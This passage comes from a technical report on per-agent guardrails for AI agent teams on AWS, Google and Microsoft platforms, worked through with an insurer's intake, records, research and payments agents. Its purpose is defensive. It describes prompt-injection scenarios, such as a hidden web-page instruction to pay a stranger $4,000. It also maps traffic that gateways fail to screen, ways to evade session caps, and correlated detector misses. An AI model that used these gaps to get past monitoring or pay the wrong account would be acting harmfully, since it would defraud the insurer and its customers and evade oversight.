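In Liu's tests, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's, which were records from a customer-service database. A setting that worked well for the insurer's research agent could therefore stop most of the records agent's work. This is a reason to test each agent on its own inputs, but Liu did not give different agents different settings.

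El Yagoubi and colleagues came closest to comparing uniform guardrails with guardrails set for each agent. When they prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, the team completed 35% to 65% of its tasks. With a prototype that let each channel carry the fields it needed, the team completed 73.9%. But the first result comes from 50 scenarios and the second from a different 120, so part of the gap may be because the first set was harder. The prototype also set rules by channel rather than by agent role. A direct test would run both arrangements on the same tasks and attacks, and count leaks, successful attacks and completed tasks.

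## Mid-2026: checks move to tool calls and gateways

In Shah's tests of agents that read cloud logs, Bedrock's guardrail did not inspect tool results at all. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, an undated post on the company's security blog, gives the reason. A guardrail on a model checks that model's prompts and replies, and much of an agent's data travels by other routes. The post lists four gaps:

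- Nothing checks a tool's parameters between the model's decision to use the tool and the moment it runs. If the insurer's research agent puts a claimant's diagnosis into a search query, the search goes ahead.
- Text from tools and outside services enters the agent unchecked.
- An agent may treat inaccurate text from outside as authoritative and give skewed advice on, say, a loan or a treatment.
- In a team, one badly configured agent can pass forbidden content to the next, because each agent's guardrail watches its own model and not the data that agents exchange through tools.

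Inaccurate text is probably the hardest of these to deal with. A web page with invented repair prices contains no hate, personal data or hidden instructions, so none of the filters in AWS's post would stop it.

By mid-2026, a company could add checks to an agent's own program or to an agent gateway, a service that routes and checks the agent's traffic to tools, models and other agents.

### Hooks around each tool

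AWS's post takes the first approach. It uses hooks, which are functions that Strands Agents runs at set moments in an agent's loop. Each hook sends text to ApplyGuardrail, AWS's stand-alone check.

| When the hook runs | What it checks | What it does on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts work | The latest user message | Replaces the message with a notice, so the model never sees the original |
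| Before a tool call | The tool's parameters | Cancels the call |
| After a tool call | The text the tool returned | Replaces the text with an error |

A developer can limit a hook to named tools and give each hook a different guardrail. The insurer could block personal data in web searches and allow it in searches of claim files, even if the same agent did both. On Bedrock's older agents and in Foundry, the guardrail is attached to the agent and applies the same rules to all its tools.

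The sample code's check on the user's message ignores the list of tool names, so an agent with two hooks runs both guardrails on every message. If the guardrail for web searches blocks personal data, it will also block a customer who gives her address, before the agent has chosen any tool. The parameter check reads only plain text values, so it skips numbers and nested data. The code also submits tool results to the guardrail as "output", so the guardrail applies its output settings, and injection detection turned on for input may not cover them. A company can test this by planting a harmless instruction in a tool result.

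A blocked result goes back to the model as a tool error, whereas a Foundry guardrail stops the agent. The research agent could therefore skip a hostile page and open another. But an agent can also reword a blocked search query and retry until one version gets through.

Some hooks don't need a classifier. Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford's *Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud* describes a warranty-claims system in which one agent looks up purchases by serial number. A function in front of the database accepts only strings of exactly twelve letters and digits. That is too short for an instruction of any length, so the check works however the attacker words it. The insurer could do the same for policy numbers, but not for search queries, which have to be free text.

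All of these hooks are in the agent's code, so a developer can leave them out. AWS suggests publishing them as an internal library, which makes them easier to add but not mandatory.

### Scores instead of verdicts

ApplyGuardrail needs a saved guardrail and reports whether that guardrail intervened. On 16 June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an alternative, InvokeGuardrailChecks. The application names the checks to run in each request and gets numbers back. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the API never blocks anything itself, so the application sets the threshold and chooses the response, such as blocking the text, letting it through or trying the step again.

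All scores run from 0 to 1. The score for harmful content measures severity, while the score for personal data measures confidence, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), a repost of an AWS article. The confidence score takes only six values, in steps of 0.2, so a rule that acts above 0.4 has the same effect as one that acts above 0.5.

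This approach appeals to the insurer because each step can have its own check. The research agent's program could check a query for personal data before sending it, then check the returned page for prompt injection. It could discard a page that scores 0.9, and keep a page that scores 0.5 but ask a person to read the summary. With a saved guardrail, the insurer can choose only from the actions AWS has built into it.

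The function covers content categories, prompt attacks and personal data. AWS's announcement does not mention denied topics or word lists, so the insurer would still need an ordinary guardrail for its rule about advice on suing a third party. The insurer would also lose the saved guardrail's numbered versions. The thresholds would be in program code, where a security team may not see a change, and if a programmer requested a score but forgot to act on it, the check would not block anything.

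### One request through AgentCore's gateway

AWS's second approach makes the decision outside the agent's program. AgentCore's Policy component, which allows or refuses tool calls at the gateway, became generally available on 3 March 2026. On 17 June, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced content checks for Policy in five regions. These let a rule depend on a call's content as well as on the caller and the tool. The checks cover calls to tools, other agents and models.

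Jinno (2026) set this up in July and described the sequence in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. Jinno works for Classmethod, the Japanese consultancy whose engineer tested AWS's first baseline.

1. The gateway intercepts the request and hands it to the policy engine, which holds the rules for that gateway.
2. The engine calls InvokeGuardrailChecks on the part of the request that the rule names, using the gateway's own permissions.
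3. It compares the score with the threshold in the rule.
4. It combines the result with all the other rules that apply, and the gateway forwards or refuses the request.

A rule against hateful text in a message to an agent would look roughly like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"<target and operation>",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when guardrails {
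  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["HATE"], [context.input.prompt])
    ["HATE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets specify who, what and where. An ARN is the unique name AWS gives each resource. The last part specifies the filter, the field to check and the threshold. If the writer of a rule sets no threshold, the default is 0.2 for harmful content and personal data and 0.4 for prompt attacks, according to Jinno.

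Jinno calls the language Cedar, which is AWS's open-source language for access rules. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now calls it Dogwood, which accepts every Cedar rule and adds conditions that Cedar cannot express, such as this one. The name `confidenceScore` may also mislead, since AWS describes the same filter's score as severity. The insurer can check which one the score measures by running the filter on the claim from the customer who was punched after a collision. That claim should score low for severity but could score high for confidence.

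According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses a request if any "forbid" rule matches. If none does, it allows the request only if at least one "permit" rule matches. An engine with no rules therefore refuses every request, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, which can block more than the writer intended. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids gold customers' refunds below $500. Gold customers would get no refunds at all, because the second rule blocks those below $500 and no rule permits larger ones. AWS's software can find conflicts of this kind before a rule takes effect, but it cannot check whether a rule matches its writer's intent. In another AWS example,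 the stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule uses a less-than sign and so refuses a refund of exactly $500.

Default denial also hides tools from agents, because when an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse. The research agent's model would not see the refund tool, so a hidden instruction could not easily get the model to call it.

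Jinno gave up this protection for the test by adding one rule that permits everything and using "forbid" rules to make exceptions. That is dangerous in a live system because each content rule has to name its action, and AWS rejected Jinno's attempt to write one for all actions. If the insurer permitted everything and later connected a new tool, the tool would work immediately without any content rule covering it. With a separate "permit" rule for each tool, the new tool would stay blocked until somebody wrote a rule for it.

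### Tying a rule to one agent

An agent's role profile on this platform is the set of rules that apply to it, so the insurer needs a way to write rules for only the payments agent. AWS's *Schema constraints* allows three kinds of limit.

A rule can name the caller, a particular gateway, and an action, which normally means one tool on one target. The caller information available to the rule depends on how the gateway checks identity. If the gateway uses IAM, AWS's access-control system, the rule can match the caller's ARN against a pattern. If it uses OAuth, a common sign-in standard, the rule can use the identity in the caller's access token and details such as a username or role.

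The IAM method suits the insurer's purpose. AWS explains that an agent on AgentCore's runtime works under an access role that the developer chooses when creating the runtime. If each of the four agents has its own role, this rule would let only the payments agent issue refunds, and only up to $100:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::IamEntity,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
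  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  principal.id like "<pattern for the payments agent's role>" &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

If the agents share an access role, no pattern can distinguish them. With OAuth, the token may identify the customer. A rule could then tell a gold customer from an ordinary one, but it could not tell the payments agent from the research agent unless the token also identified the agent.

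The information in a token has a great advantage over the tool's parameters because the model does not write it. A manipulated payments agent can request any amount and account number, but it can't give itself another identity.

The insurer could instead give each agent its own gateway. AWS's *PolicyEngine* says each engine belongs to one gateway, so this would keep the four profiles separate. But any rule meant for all four agents would then need four copies, and someone would have to keep them identical.

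AWS may soon make identity easier to manage. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), relying partly on press coverage of AWS's conference on 1 December, reports a preview in which every agent and sub-agent gets a verifiable identity with its own credentials. AWS had not yet explained how this would work with existing access roles. (The Bedrock Gateway in the article's title is a separate product that limits spending on models.)

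### Log-only mode and output suppression

The insurer should test its thresholds rather than guess them, and AgentCore allows this by letting each rule be active or log-only. AWS evaluates both kinds side by side but enforces only the active ones. The insurer could therefore enforce its existing threshold of 0.4 while logging the results of a proposed threshold of 0.2, then count how many more legitimate calls the stricter rule would have stopped. Foundry has no equivalent for agents, because its agent guardrails cannot annotate without blocking.

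The whole engine also has a log-only mode, which overrides the modes set for individual rules. AWS warns that an engine in log-only mode cannot refuse anything, even if every rule in it is active. An insurer that forgot to switch the engine back after a trial would be logging decisions without enforcing them. Setting a single rule to log-only can instead block a tool. If the tool's only "permit" rule is log-only and the engine is enforcing, the engine denies all calls to that tool by default.

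A third kind of rule, `suppressOutput`, checks the response after an authorised action has finished and withholds it if it breaks the rule. This suits a search of claim files, where any harm would come from the returned text. It is less useful for refunds, because the money has already gone by the time the rule acts, and a payments agent that receives an error instead of a confirmation might issue the refund again.

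### What one developer's trials found

Jinno's trials were small and used a preview version of AWS's command-line tool, but they are more informative than the announcement. The gateway blocked an English threat of violence and let a greeting through. It also blocked a Japanese threat sent to an agent. When Jinno sent the same Japanese phrase to a model through the gateway, the gateway blocked three of four attempts.

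Four attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely; it could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Jinno's explanation is that the score varies slightly between calls and was close to the threshold, and that Japanese text tends to score lower than English. Whatever the cause, the result qualifies one of AWS's main claims for Policy. A rule based on a classifier's score may produce different decisions for the same request, even though the comparison with the threshold is exact, whereas a rule based on a refund amount always produces the same decision.

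Output suppression caused more trouble. Many chat services stream a reply, meaning that they show it piece by piece as the model writes it. To check a reply for an email address, the gateway needs the whole text. In Jinno's trials, a `suppressOutput` rule either delayed a streamed reply or replaced it with an error:

| Where the reply came from | What the user received |
|---|---|
| A model on Bedrock | Nothing for about 10 seconds, then the whole reply at once |
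| A model on Microsoft's Azure | An error |
| An agent on AgentCore's runtime | An error |

Non-streaming replies worked properly. The gateway returned an ordinary answer and withheld one that contained an email address. Rules that check only the input did not affect streaming. Deleting the `suppressOutput` rule did not restore normal streaming, so Jinno had to switch the engine to log-only or replace it. AWS may have fixed this since July, but the insurer should test output rules on a separate engine before using them at intake.

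In another trial, the engine could not evaluate a rule, so the gateway refused requests, which was inconvenient but safer than letting them through unchecked. Jinno had written one rule to cover both the Bedrock model and the Azure model. AWS accepted it, but the gateway then refused every request to the Azure model, including harmless ones, with a message that it could not evaluate a guardrail rule. Using two separate rules worked.

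It does the same with detectors from other companies. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) reports that rules can use four checks from the security company Check Point, and that AgentCore blocks the interaction if Check Point is unavailable, rejects the customer's key or returns an error. The insurer would want this for the payments agent, but at intake, an outage at Check Point could close the claims desk. The text also goes to Check Point, which matters if it contains a diagnosis.

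### Rules that remember the session

AgentCore's temporal rules account for what has already happened in the session, so they can stop some of the repeated $90 refunds that a $100 limit allows.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up transfers over a set period and refuses any that would bring the total to the cap or above. With a $300 cap, the insurer would pay three $90 refunds and refuse a fourth, which would bring the total to $360. But the total covers only one session. AWS says its similar limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, because callers supply the session identifier and can reset the count with a new one. A fraudster could avoid the refund cap in the same way by opening four chats, if each chat became a new session.

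Another rule in AWS's guide may be more valuable to the insurer. It allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour. If a hidden instruction on a web page gave the intake agent a stranger's account number, the agent's refund request would fail even if no classifier had recognised the attack.

In a team, the records agent would do the lookup and the payments agent would make the transfer. AWS requires every such rule to match events on the same gateway, and the history belongs to one session, so both agents would have to use the same gateway and session identifier. This is a reason not to give each agent its own gateway, because the payments agent's engine would then have no record of the lookup.

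### The closing of Bedrock Agents

On 30 July 2026, AWS closed its older agent service, now called Bedrock Agents Classic, to new customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, accounts that had used the service in the previous 12 months can keep creating agents. Existing agents continue to work but will get no new features and no models released after that date. AWS has set no deadline for customers to leave the service.

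New users can no longer give each agent one guardrail in its saved settings. On AWS, a guardrail on the model still applies when an agent on AgentCore calls that model, and gateway rules replace the guardrail on the agent.

Gateway rules are not interchangeable with the old guardrail, which was attached to the agent and checked the user's messages and the agent's replies wherever the request came from. Gateway rules check only traffic that passes through the gateway. If the insurer moved its intake agent to AgentCore and its website called the agent's runtime directly, the rules would check neither the customer's message nor the reply. For the rules to apply, the website would have to call the agent through the gateway, as Jinno's test did.

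Teams of agents change more. AWS describes AgentCore's support for them as limited. A supervisor can call other agents as tools, but companies must write their own code for anything more elaborate. AgentCore has no simple equivalent of routing mode, in which the service forwarded a collaborator's answer straight to the user. Companies with fast routed teams lose a feature they may have relied on, but new customers avoid the risk that only the records agent's lenient guardrail would check a reply to the public.

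For teams that use the gateway, treating agents as tools also settles a question that AWS's older documentation left open. When the intake agent calls the research agent through the gateway, a rule can check both the request and the answer for hidden instructions, as with any other gateway traffic. The rules don't apply if both agents run inside one program and call each other there, because those calls never pass through the gateway.

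### Google's Agent Gateway

Google's gateway, generally available since July, uses Model Armor for its content checks. Kannan and colleagues, writing while it was in private preview, describe what happens when one agent calls another. The gateway intercepts the call, verifies the calling agent's identity and checks whether it has permission to call the other agent. Model Armor then examines the text. The call must pass both the access check and the content check.

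An administrator attaches Model Armor templates to the gateway, not to individual agents. One gateway handles traffic between clients and agents, another handles traffic from agents to the outside, and each can use different templates for requests and responses. If the insurer's research and records agents send their traffic through the same gateway, they share its templates and face the earlier dilemma about personal data again. Giving each agent its own gateway would avoid this problem. AgentCore can handle the same case on one gateway with rules that name the caller.

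The warranty system in the white paper has this conflict. Kannan and colleagues say that Model Armor will stop the agent that reads customer records from leaking personal information to the shipping agent. But the shipping agent needs a name and address to print a label. The records agent supplies them, and the case manager passes them on, though it is supposed to have no access to personal information. A template that blocked names and addresses on this route would stop every delivery.

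What Model Armor screens depends on the traffic's format. Google Cloud publishes a long list of what is screened, and the gateway lets through anything not on it. In the table, ADK stands for Google's Agent Development Kit and A2A for the Agent2Agent protocol.

| Traffic | Screened | Let through unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| Client to agent | One type of streamed query, for ADK agents on Google's own runtime | Other types of query, agents built with other toolkits, error messages |
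| Agent to agent | Ordinary messages and agent descriptions in A2A version 1 | Streamed messages, requests for the state of a task, older versions |
| Agent to MCP tool | Tool calls and results, stored prompts, errors from tools | Lists of tools, resources, notifications, streaming transports |
| Agent to outside model | Requests and replies in OpenAI's format, if not streamed | Streamed replies, other formats |

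The exclusion of tool lists matters because an agent's model reads the list to decide which tool to use. A hostile MCP server could put an instruction in a tool's description, and Model Armor would not screen it. The exclusion of MCP's streaming transports is hard to interpret. Streamable HTTP is the standard way to reach a remote MCP server, so read literally, the exclusion would leave most remote servers unscreened, which would contradict the entry for tool calls. Google may mean to exclude only replies that arrive in pieces. The insurer could find out by having a test server return a phrase that its Model Armor template forbids.

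The gateway does not screen PDFs or other uploaded documents either. Google advises developers to send those to Model Armor themselves.

If the template is set to block rather than only log, a violation found by Model Armor causes the client to get an error or the gateway to end the agent's connection. Google's gateway documentation doesn't cover what happens if Model Armor fails. When it fails in the platform's direct connection to Gemini models, the platform continues without screening. The gateway might do the same. The insurer can check this in a test project by removing the gateway's permission to call Model Armor and then sending a forbidden phrase. If the phrase gets through, the payments agent needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on Model Armor.

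Google also keeps a registry of agents and tools. Agents on its runtime are registered automatically, developers can add outside tools and services, and the gateway blocks anything that is unregistered or lacks permission. Since Model Armor checks incoming requests only for ADK agents on Google's runtime, it would not check what a customer writes directly to an agent hosted elsewhere, even if that agent is registered. It would check what the insurer's own agents send to that agent, if they use a supported A2A format. The documentation does not cover outside agents separately, and nothing in it suggests that the calls such an agent makes to its own tools pass through the gateway.

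### Microsoft's gateway for MCP tools

Foundry's four checkpoints cannot scan traffic to MCP servers. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* describes a gateway for that traffic. An administrator can use it to limit the number of calls, accept only certain network addresses, remove sensitive headers and require authentication, but none of the policies in the guide scans the text for hidden instructions or personal data.

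The two controls therefore complement each other less than one might hope:

| How the agent reaches the tool | Foundry's content checks | Microsoft's gateway |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint or an OpenAPI tool | Yes | No |
| MCP server, added in the portal after the gateway | No | Yes |
| MCP server, added in the portal before the gateway | No | No |
| MCP server, added in code or with sign-in that Microsoft manages | No | No |
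| Function in the developer's own program | No | No |

No row in the table has both a check on the text of each call and a limit on the number of calls. If the insurer offers its refund program as an OpenAPI tool, Foundry can check the text of each call, but this gateway cannot limit the number of calls. If the insurer offers it through an MCP server, the gateway can limit the number of calls, but Foundry cannot check their text.

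Foundry sets a tool's route when a developer creates the tool, so tools created before a gateway is connected continue to bypass it. The developer has to recreate each of these tools and check that its address now points to the gateway.

Microsoft's sample limit of 60 calls a minute also needs adjusting. The guide describes it as a limit for each project or user, but the sample counts calls by network address. If the insurer's four agents shared an address, a busy research agent could use up the allowance and leave the payments agent waiting. The gateway does not log the details of tool calls, so the insurer would have to check the MCP server's logs to see what an agent had asked for.

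### Traffic that never reaches a gateway

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, and AWS claims enforcement only for tool traffic "routed through the Gateway".

On AWS, an agent can run functions in its own program without contacting the gateway. The instructions for moving from Bedrock Agents also add AgentCore's browser and code-running tool separately from the gateway tools, which suggests that traffic from these two bypasses the gateway as well. That would be a problem for the insurer, because gateway rules couldn't check the strangers' web pages that a research agent reads with that browser. A hook in the agent's program, or a search service connected through the gateway, would let the insurer check the text.

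Google's gateway also misses work done inside an agent's program, and calls that agents on other companies' systems make to their own tools. On Microsoft's platform, only newly created MCP tools of certain kinds use the gateway. Calls between Foundry agents go through neither the gateway nor the content scan.

A company can close some of these routes with network and access controls. In the warranty system, Kannan and colleagues configure the agents' runtimes to refuse direct calls from one another, so these calls must go through the gateway. A proxy restricts the shipping agent to approved addresses. The insurer could use the same approach for its refund program, where it matters most, by making the program accept calls only from the gateway. The program would then refuse any direct call from a payments agent, whether it resulted from a programmer's shortcut or an attacker's instruction.

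## Choosing settings for each role, and what layering adds

The insurer can now check nearly every message its agents send, so it has to decide what each check should look for and what happens when it finds something. The warranty-claims system that Kannan and colleagues designed is the closest official model. For each agent, they set out its goal, the systems it may reach, the worst mistake it could make and a control against that mistake. The agent that sorts claims can't ship or pay for anything, so its errors send claims to the wrong place but lose no money. The agent that ships replacements can lose money, so a person has to click "Approve" before it acts. The system is a worked example rather than a live deployment, so there is no record of attacks or false alarms.

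### Settings for the four agents

The table below applies the same method to the insurer. It assumes the four agents run on AgentCore as separate programs and send all their traffic through one gateway, where rules can specify both the caller and the tool. "Fixed fields" means a message may contain only certain items in a set format, such as a claim number or a date. The insurer's own code enforces this, much as the warranty system's code does for serial numbers.

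| | Intake | Records | Research | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Customers' messages, answers from the other agents | Policies and claim files | Public web pages | Claim number, amount, account |
| Tools | The other three agents | Search of claim files, read-only | Web search and page reader | Refund function |
| Main risk | Direct injection, improper replies | Disclosing another customer's file | Passing on hidden instructions, leaking data in a query | Paying the wrong person or too much |
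| Check on input | Prompt attacks (moderate), harmful content, denied topics | Fixed fields | Fixed fields: postcode, date, damaged part | Fixed fields |
| Check on tool calls | Fixed fields for each agent | Claim belongs to this customer | Personal data (strict) | Amount and account |
| Check on tool responses | Prompt attacks | Prompt attacks, log-only at first | Prompt attacks (strict) | Fixed fields |
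| Check on output | Harmful content, denied topics, masking of bank and social security numbers | Only the fields requested; personal data allowed | Fixed fields: hail or no hail, date, repair price | Paid, refused or waiting |
| Action on detection | Ask the customer to rephrase, then offer a person | Refuse and alert staff | Cancel the query, or drop the page and try another | Hold the refund for a person |
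| Access rule | May call the other agents, but not the claim files or refund function | May search this customer's claims, but not the web | May read approved websites, but not claim files | Up to $100 per refund and under $300 per session, to the account on file; more needs approval |

AWS's default threshold for prompt attacks, 0.4, is a reasonable starting point for the intake agent, and a threshold of 0.2 would make the research agent's check stricter. AWS recommends a similar division in its post on hooks, with a full guardrail on incoming messages, lighter and often fixed checks on tool calls, and detection of unwanted content in the external material that tools retrieve.

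The insurer's own program should check the intake agent's replies, using a saved guardrail. Gateway rules can't mask text or detect denied topics, and in Jinno's trials the output rules delayed or broke streamed replies.

On Foundry, the insurer would have to give up masking, as well as the injection check on answers that reach the intake agent through the Agent2Agent tool. On Google's platform, the research and records agents would need separate gateways to have different personal-data settings.

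### Why the settings differ

The agents' settings differ most on personal data. No filter blocks it in the records agent's answers. A filter would be a poor control there anyway, because it can recognise a name but can't tell whether the name belongs to the customer in the chat. The claim-search program can tell, if it uses the customer's sign-in to decide which files to return. The research agent never needs a claimant's name, so a query that contains one is a mistake or an attack.

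The research agent gets the strictest injection check, because a false alarm only makes it switch to another page. The records agent needs the check too, since claim files can also contain text from strangers, such as garage invoices and letters from other drivers. But one detector in Liu's tests flagged two thirds of ordinary customer-service records. The insurer should therefore log the results of the records agent's check, without blocking anything, until it has measured the false alarms.

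AWS is testing a check that may help at intake. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that the check, announced on 29 November, takes earlier turns of the conversation into account. AWS designed it to find attacks spread over several messages and to recognise harmless instructions that resemble attacks, so it might not block the customer who asks the agent to ignore her last message. Only approved customers in two American regions can use it, and the announcement gives no detection rates.

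Filters for hate and violence matter most where the company talks to the public. They matter less for claim files, which routinely describe injuries and assaults, and for the payments agent, whose fixed fields leave no room for abusive text.

What a guardrail should do when it detects a problem depends on how much harm a delay would do. Wheatley reports that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. The insurer can limit the waiting by having a person review only refunds above $100. On AWS, a gateway rule can block a transfer unless there was an approval earlier in the same session. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification also lets rules use approvals and earlier tool calls, but the company running the agent has to supply that history from its own program each time.

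### A hostile web page on its way to a refund

Imagine that the research agent, looking for hail reports, opens a page with a hidden instruction to pay $4,000 into a stranger's account. The insurer has seven chances to stop it:

| Where the instruction has got to | What could stop it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The web page | List of approved websites | The instruction is in a reader's comment on an approved site |
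| The tool response | Strict injection check | The detector misses it among the ordinary text |
| The research agent's answer | Fixed fields | It changes a permitted field, such as the repair price |
| The intake agent's history | Injection check on the answer | The same detector misses it again |
| The request to the payments agent | Fixed fields, compared with the claim | The claim file has no figure to compare |
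| The call to the refund function | $100 limit, account on file | The refund is small and goes to the customer's own account |
| The approval queue | A person who reads the claim | The person approves without reading |

The fixed fields in the research agent's answer may be the most useful of these controls. An answer that can contain only a date, a price and whether it hailed has no field for an account number. Kannan and colleagues use the same idea in the warranty system, where the agent that reads customer records reduces coverage details to a status such as "Covered" or "Expired".

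A false price could still get through. If a dishonest garage published an inflated price, no injection detector would flag it, because a price is what the agent was looking for. The insurer would need to compare it with other quotes or with its own past claims.

Once a request reaches the refund function, the page's persuasiveness no longer matters. Under the insurer's rules, the worst remaining result is an undeserved refund of up to $100, or several below the session cap, to the customer's own account. Planting the instruction would therefore benefit a customer but not a stranger.

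### What a second check adds

Seven chances sound like a lot, but they help less if they fail for the same reasons. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that examine the same input:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each check misses alone. The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the checks' errors are independent and, if their miss rates are equal, 1 when they miss exactly the same attacks. As an illustration, take two checks that each miss 20%:

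| Correlation between errors | Calculation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% |

If the two checks make independent errors, the second catches four fifths of the attacks that the first one misses. It catches two fifths if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and none if their errors are identical.

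Role profiles on one platform tend to fall near the bottom of this table because they usually share detectors. Microsoft uses classifiers from one service, Azure AI Content Safety, for the risk categories in Foundry guardrails, so two Foundry agents may miss the same content even if their profiles were carefully designed to differ.

Different thresholds don't fix this. In the earlier invented example, a detector missed 8 of 20 attacks with its threshold at 0.8 and 2 of 20 with it at 0.4. If one agent uses 0.8 and another uses 0.4 on the same text, both miss the two attacks that score below 0.4, because those scores are also below 0.8. The pair misses 10% of attacks, the same as the stricter check alone. If the errors were independent, the pair would miss 4%.

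In practice the second check often examines different text, which weakens the correlation. The intake agent receives the research agent's answer, not the page. If that answer were free text, it might drop the surrounding material that hid the instruction from the detector, or reword the instruction so politely that the detector misses it.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real checks miss the same things. The test used 1,119 actions an agent might propose, such as commands and changes to cloud settings. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked. Four language models judged each action, and a separate layer of 174 fixed rules checked its text for patterns.

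| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the two language models' errors had a correlation of about 0.43, close to the middle row of the illustration. Although the fixed rules missed more than either model did, pairing a model with the rules worked better than pairing the two models. Using models from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge's errors overlapped with the Anthropic models' errors about as much as the Anthropic models' errors overlapped with one another.

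The insurer could add Check Point's detection at AWS's gateway as a second check for prompt attacks. It might catch attacks that AWS's detector misses, but detectors from different suppliers may still miss the same ones. To find out, the insurer would have to count the attacks that both miss.

Yang's result supports pairing content checks with fixed rules, but the judges were general language models, not the classifiers in cloud guardrails, and nobody reworked the actions to get past the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud accounts and software deployment, which they did not cover well. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the errors of the rules and the models overlapped more, about halfway between independent and identical.

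Improving one check can also add nothing to the system as a whole. When Yang added a set of cloud rules to the fixed-rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss. But the new rules caught no action that had got past any group of three judges. An insurer that bought a detector for its published accuracy could likewise find that it catches nothing the insurer's other checks miss.

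Attacking a complete system gives worse results still. Alotaibi and Ahmed put six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, and used a program that searched for prompts to defeat them. The best single safeguard let through 65% of the harmful requests. Testing each safeguard separately suggested that all six together would let through 47%, but the assembled system let through 57%, which is less than half the expected improvement. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says it is still an open question whether the layers of an agent system fail independently enough for defence in depth to give real assurance.

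### The agent an attacker would choose

A check on one agent does not stop an attack that enters through another. Suppose three of the insurer's agents miss 2%, 5% and 30% of attacks. An attacker who picks an agent at random gets through about 12% of the time, but one who knows which agent is weakest gets through 30% of the time. An attacker who tries each agent once has about a 35% chance of getting through at least once, if the errors are independent.

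Attackers can often find out which agent is weakest. Unit 42's researchers used an ordinary chat window to get agents on an unprotected team to describe their roles and tools. An attacker without those descriptions can still try each route and see what happens.

Lowering the best-protected agent's attack success rate from 2% to 1% would therefore do nothing against an attacker who targets the weakest agent. Lowering the weakest agent's rate from 30% to 10% would cut that attacker's success by two thirds. The average over all agents is a poor target because the insurer could improve it without making the easiest attack any harder.

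How much a weak agent matters depends on what it can do and which agents rely on its output. The research agent can't pay anyone, but if the intake agent acts on its free-text summaries, a 30% miss rate at the research agent is nearly as serious as the same rate at intake. If the summaries use fixed fields instead of free text, much less can pass from one agent to the next.

### False alarms and delay

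Each added check can also block legitimate work. The insurer's three collaborators each have four checkpoints, so handling the hail claim involves twelve checks. If each check wrongly stops 1% of legitimate tasks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one wrongly stops the work is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so twelve checks in sequence add 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Checking the intake agent as well would add eight more, two for the customer's message and the final reply and six for the agent's three requests and their answers. The total of twenty checks would raise the share of clean tasks interrupted to 18% and the delay to 1–2 seconds.

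AWS notes that agents often take dozens of steps for a single request. With 36 checks, the same 1% false-positive rate per check would interrupt 30% of clean tasks. To keep interruptions to 5% with twelve checks, the false-positive rate per check could be no higher than about 0.4%.

False alarms disrupt less work when they fall on the same messages, because a message stopped by three checks still interrupts only one task. In the extreme case, twelve checks with identical errors would interrupt 1% of tasks. However, the same overlap makes layers weak against attacks.

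That saving can disappear when the layers affect one another. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The complete system refused 83. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Filters that only pass or block text should not interact this way, although masking changes the text that later checks receive.

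The insurer can save time and reduce false alarms by running fixed checks first. AWS recommends combining quick checks, such as format checks and lists of allowed values, with checks that use AI. A format check on a policy number takes almost no time, and if the number is invalid, the classifier doesn't need to run. Classifiers that examine the same message can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest one.

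### Testing the whole system

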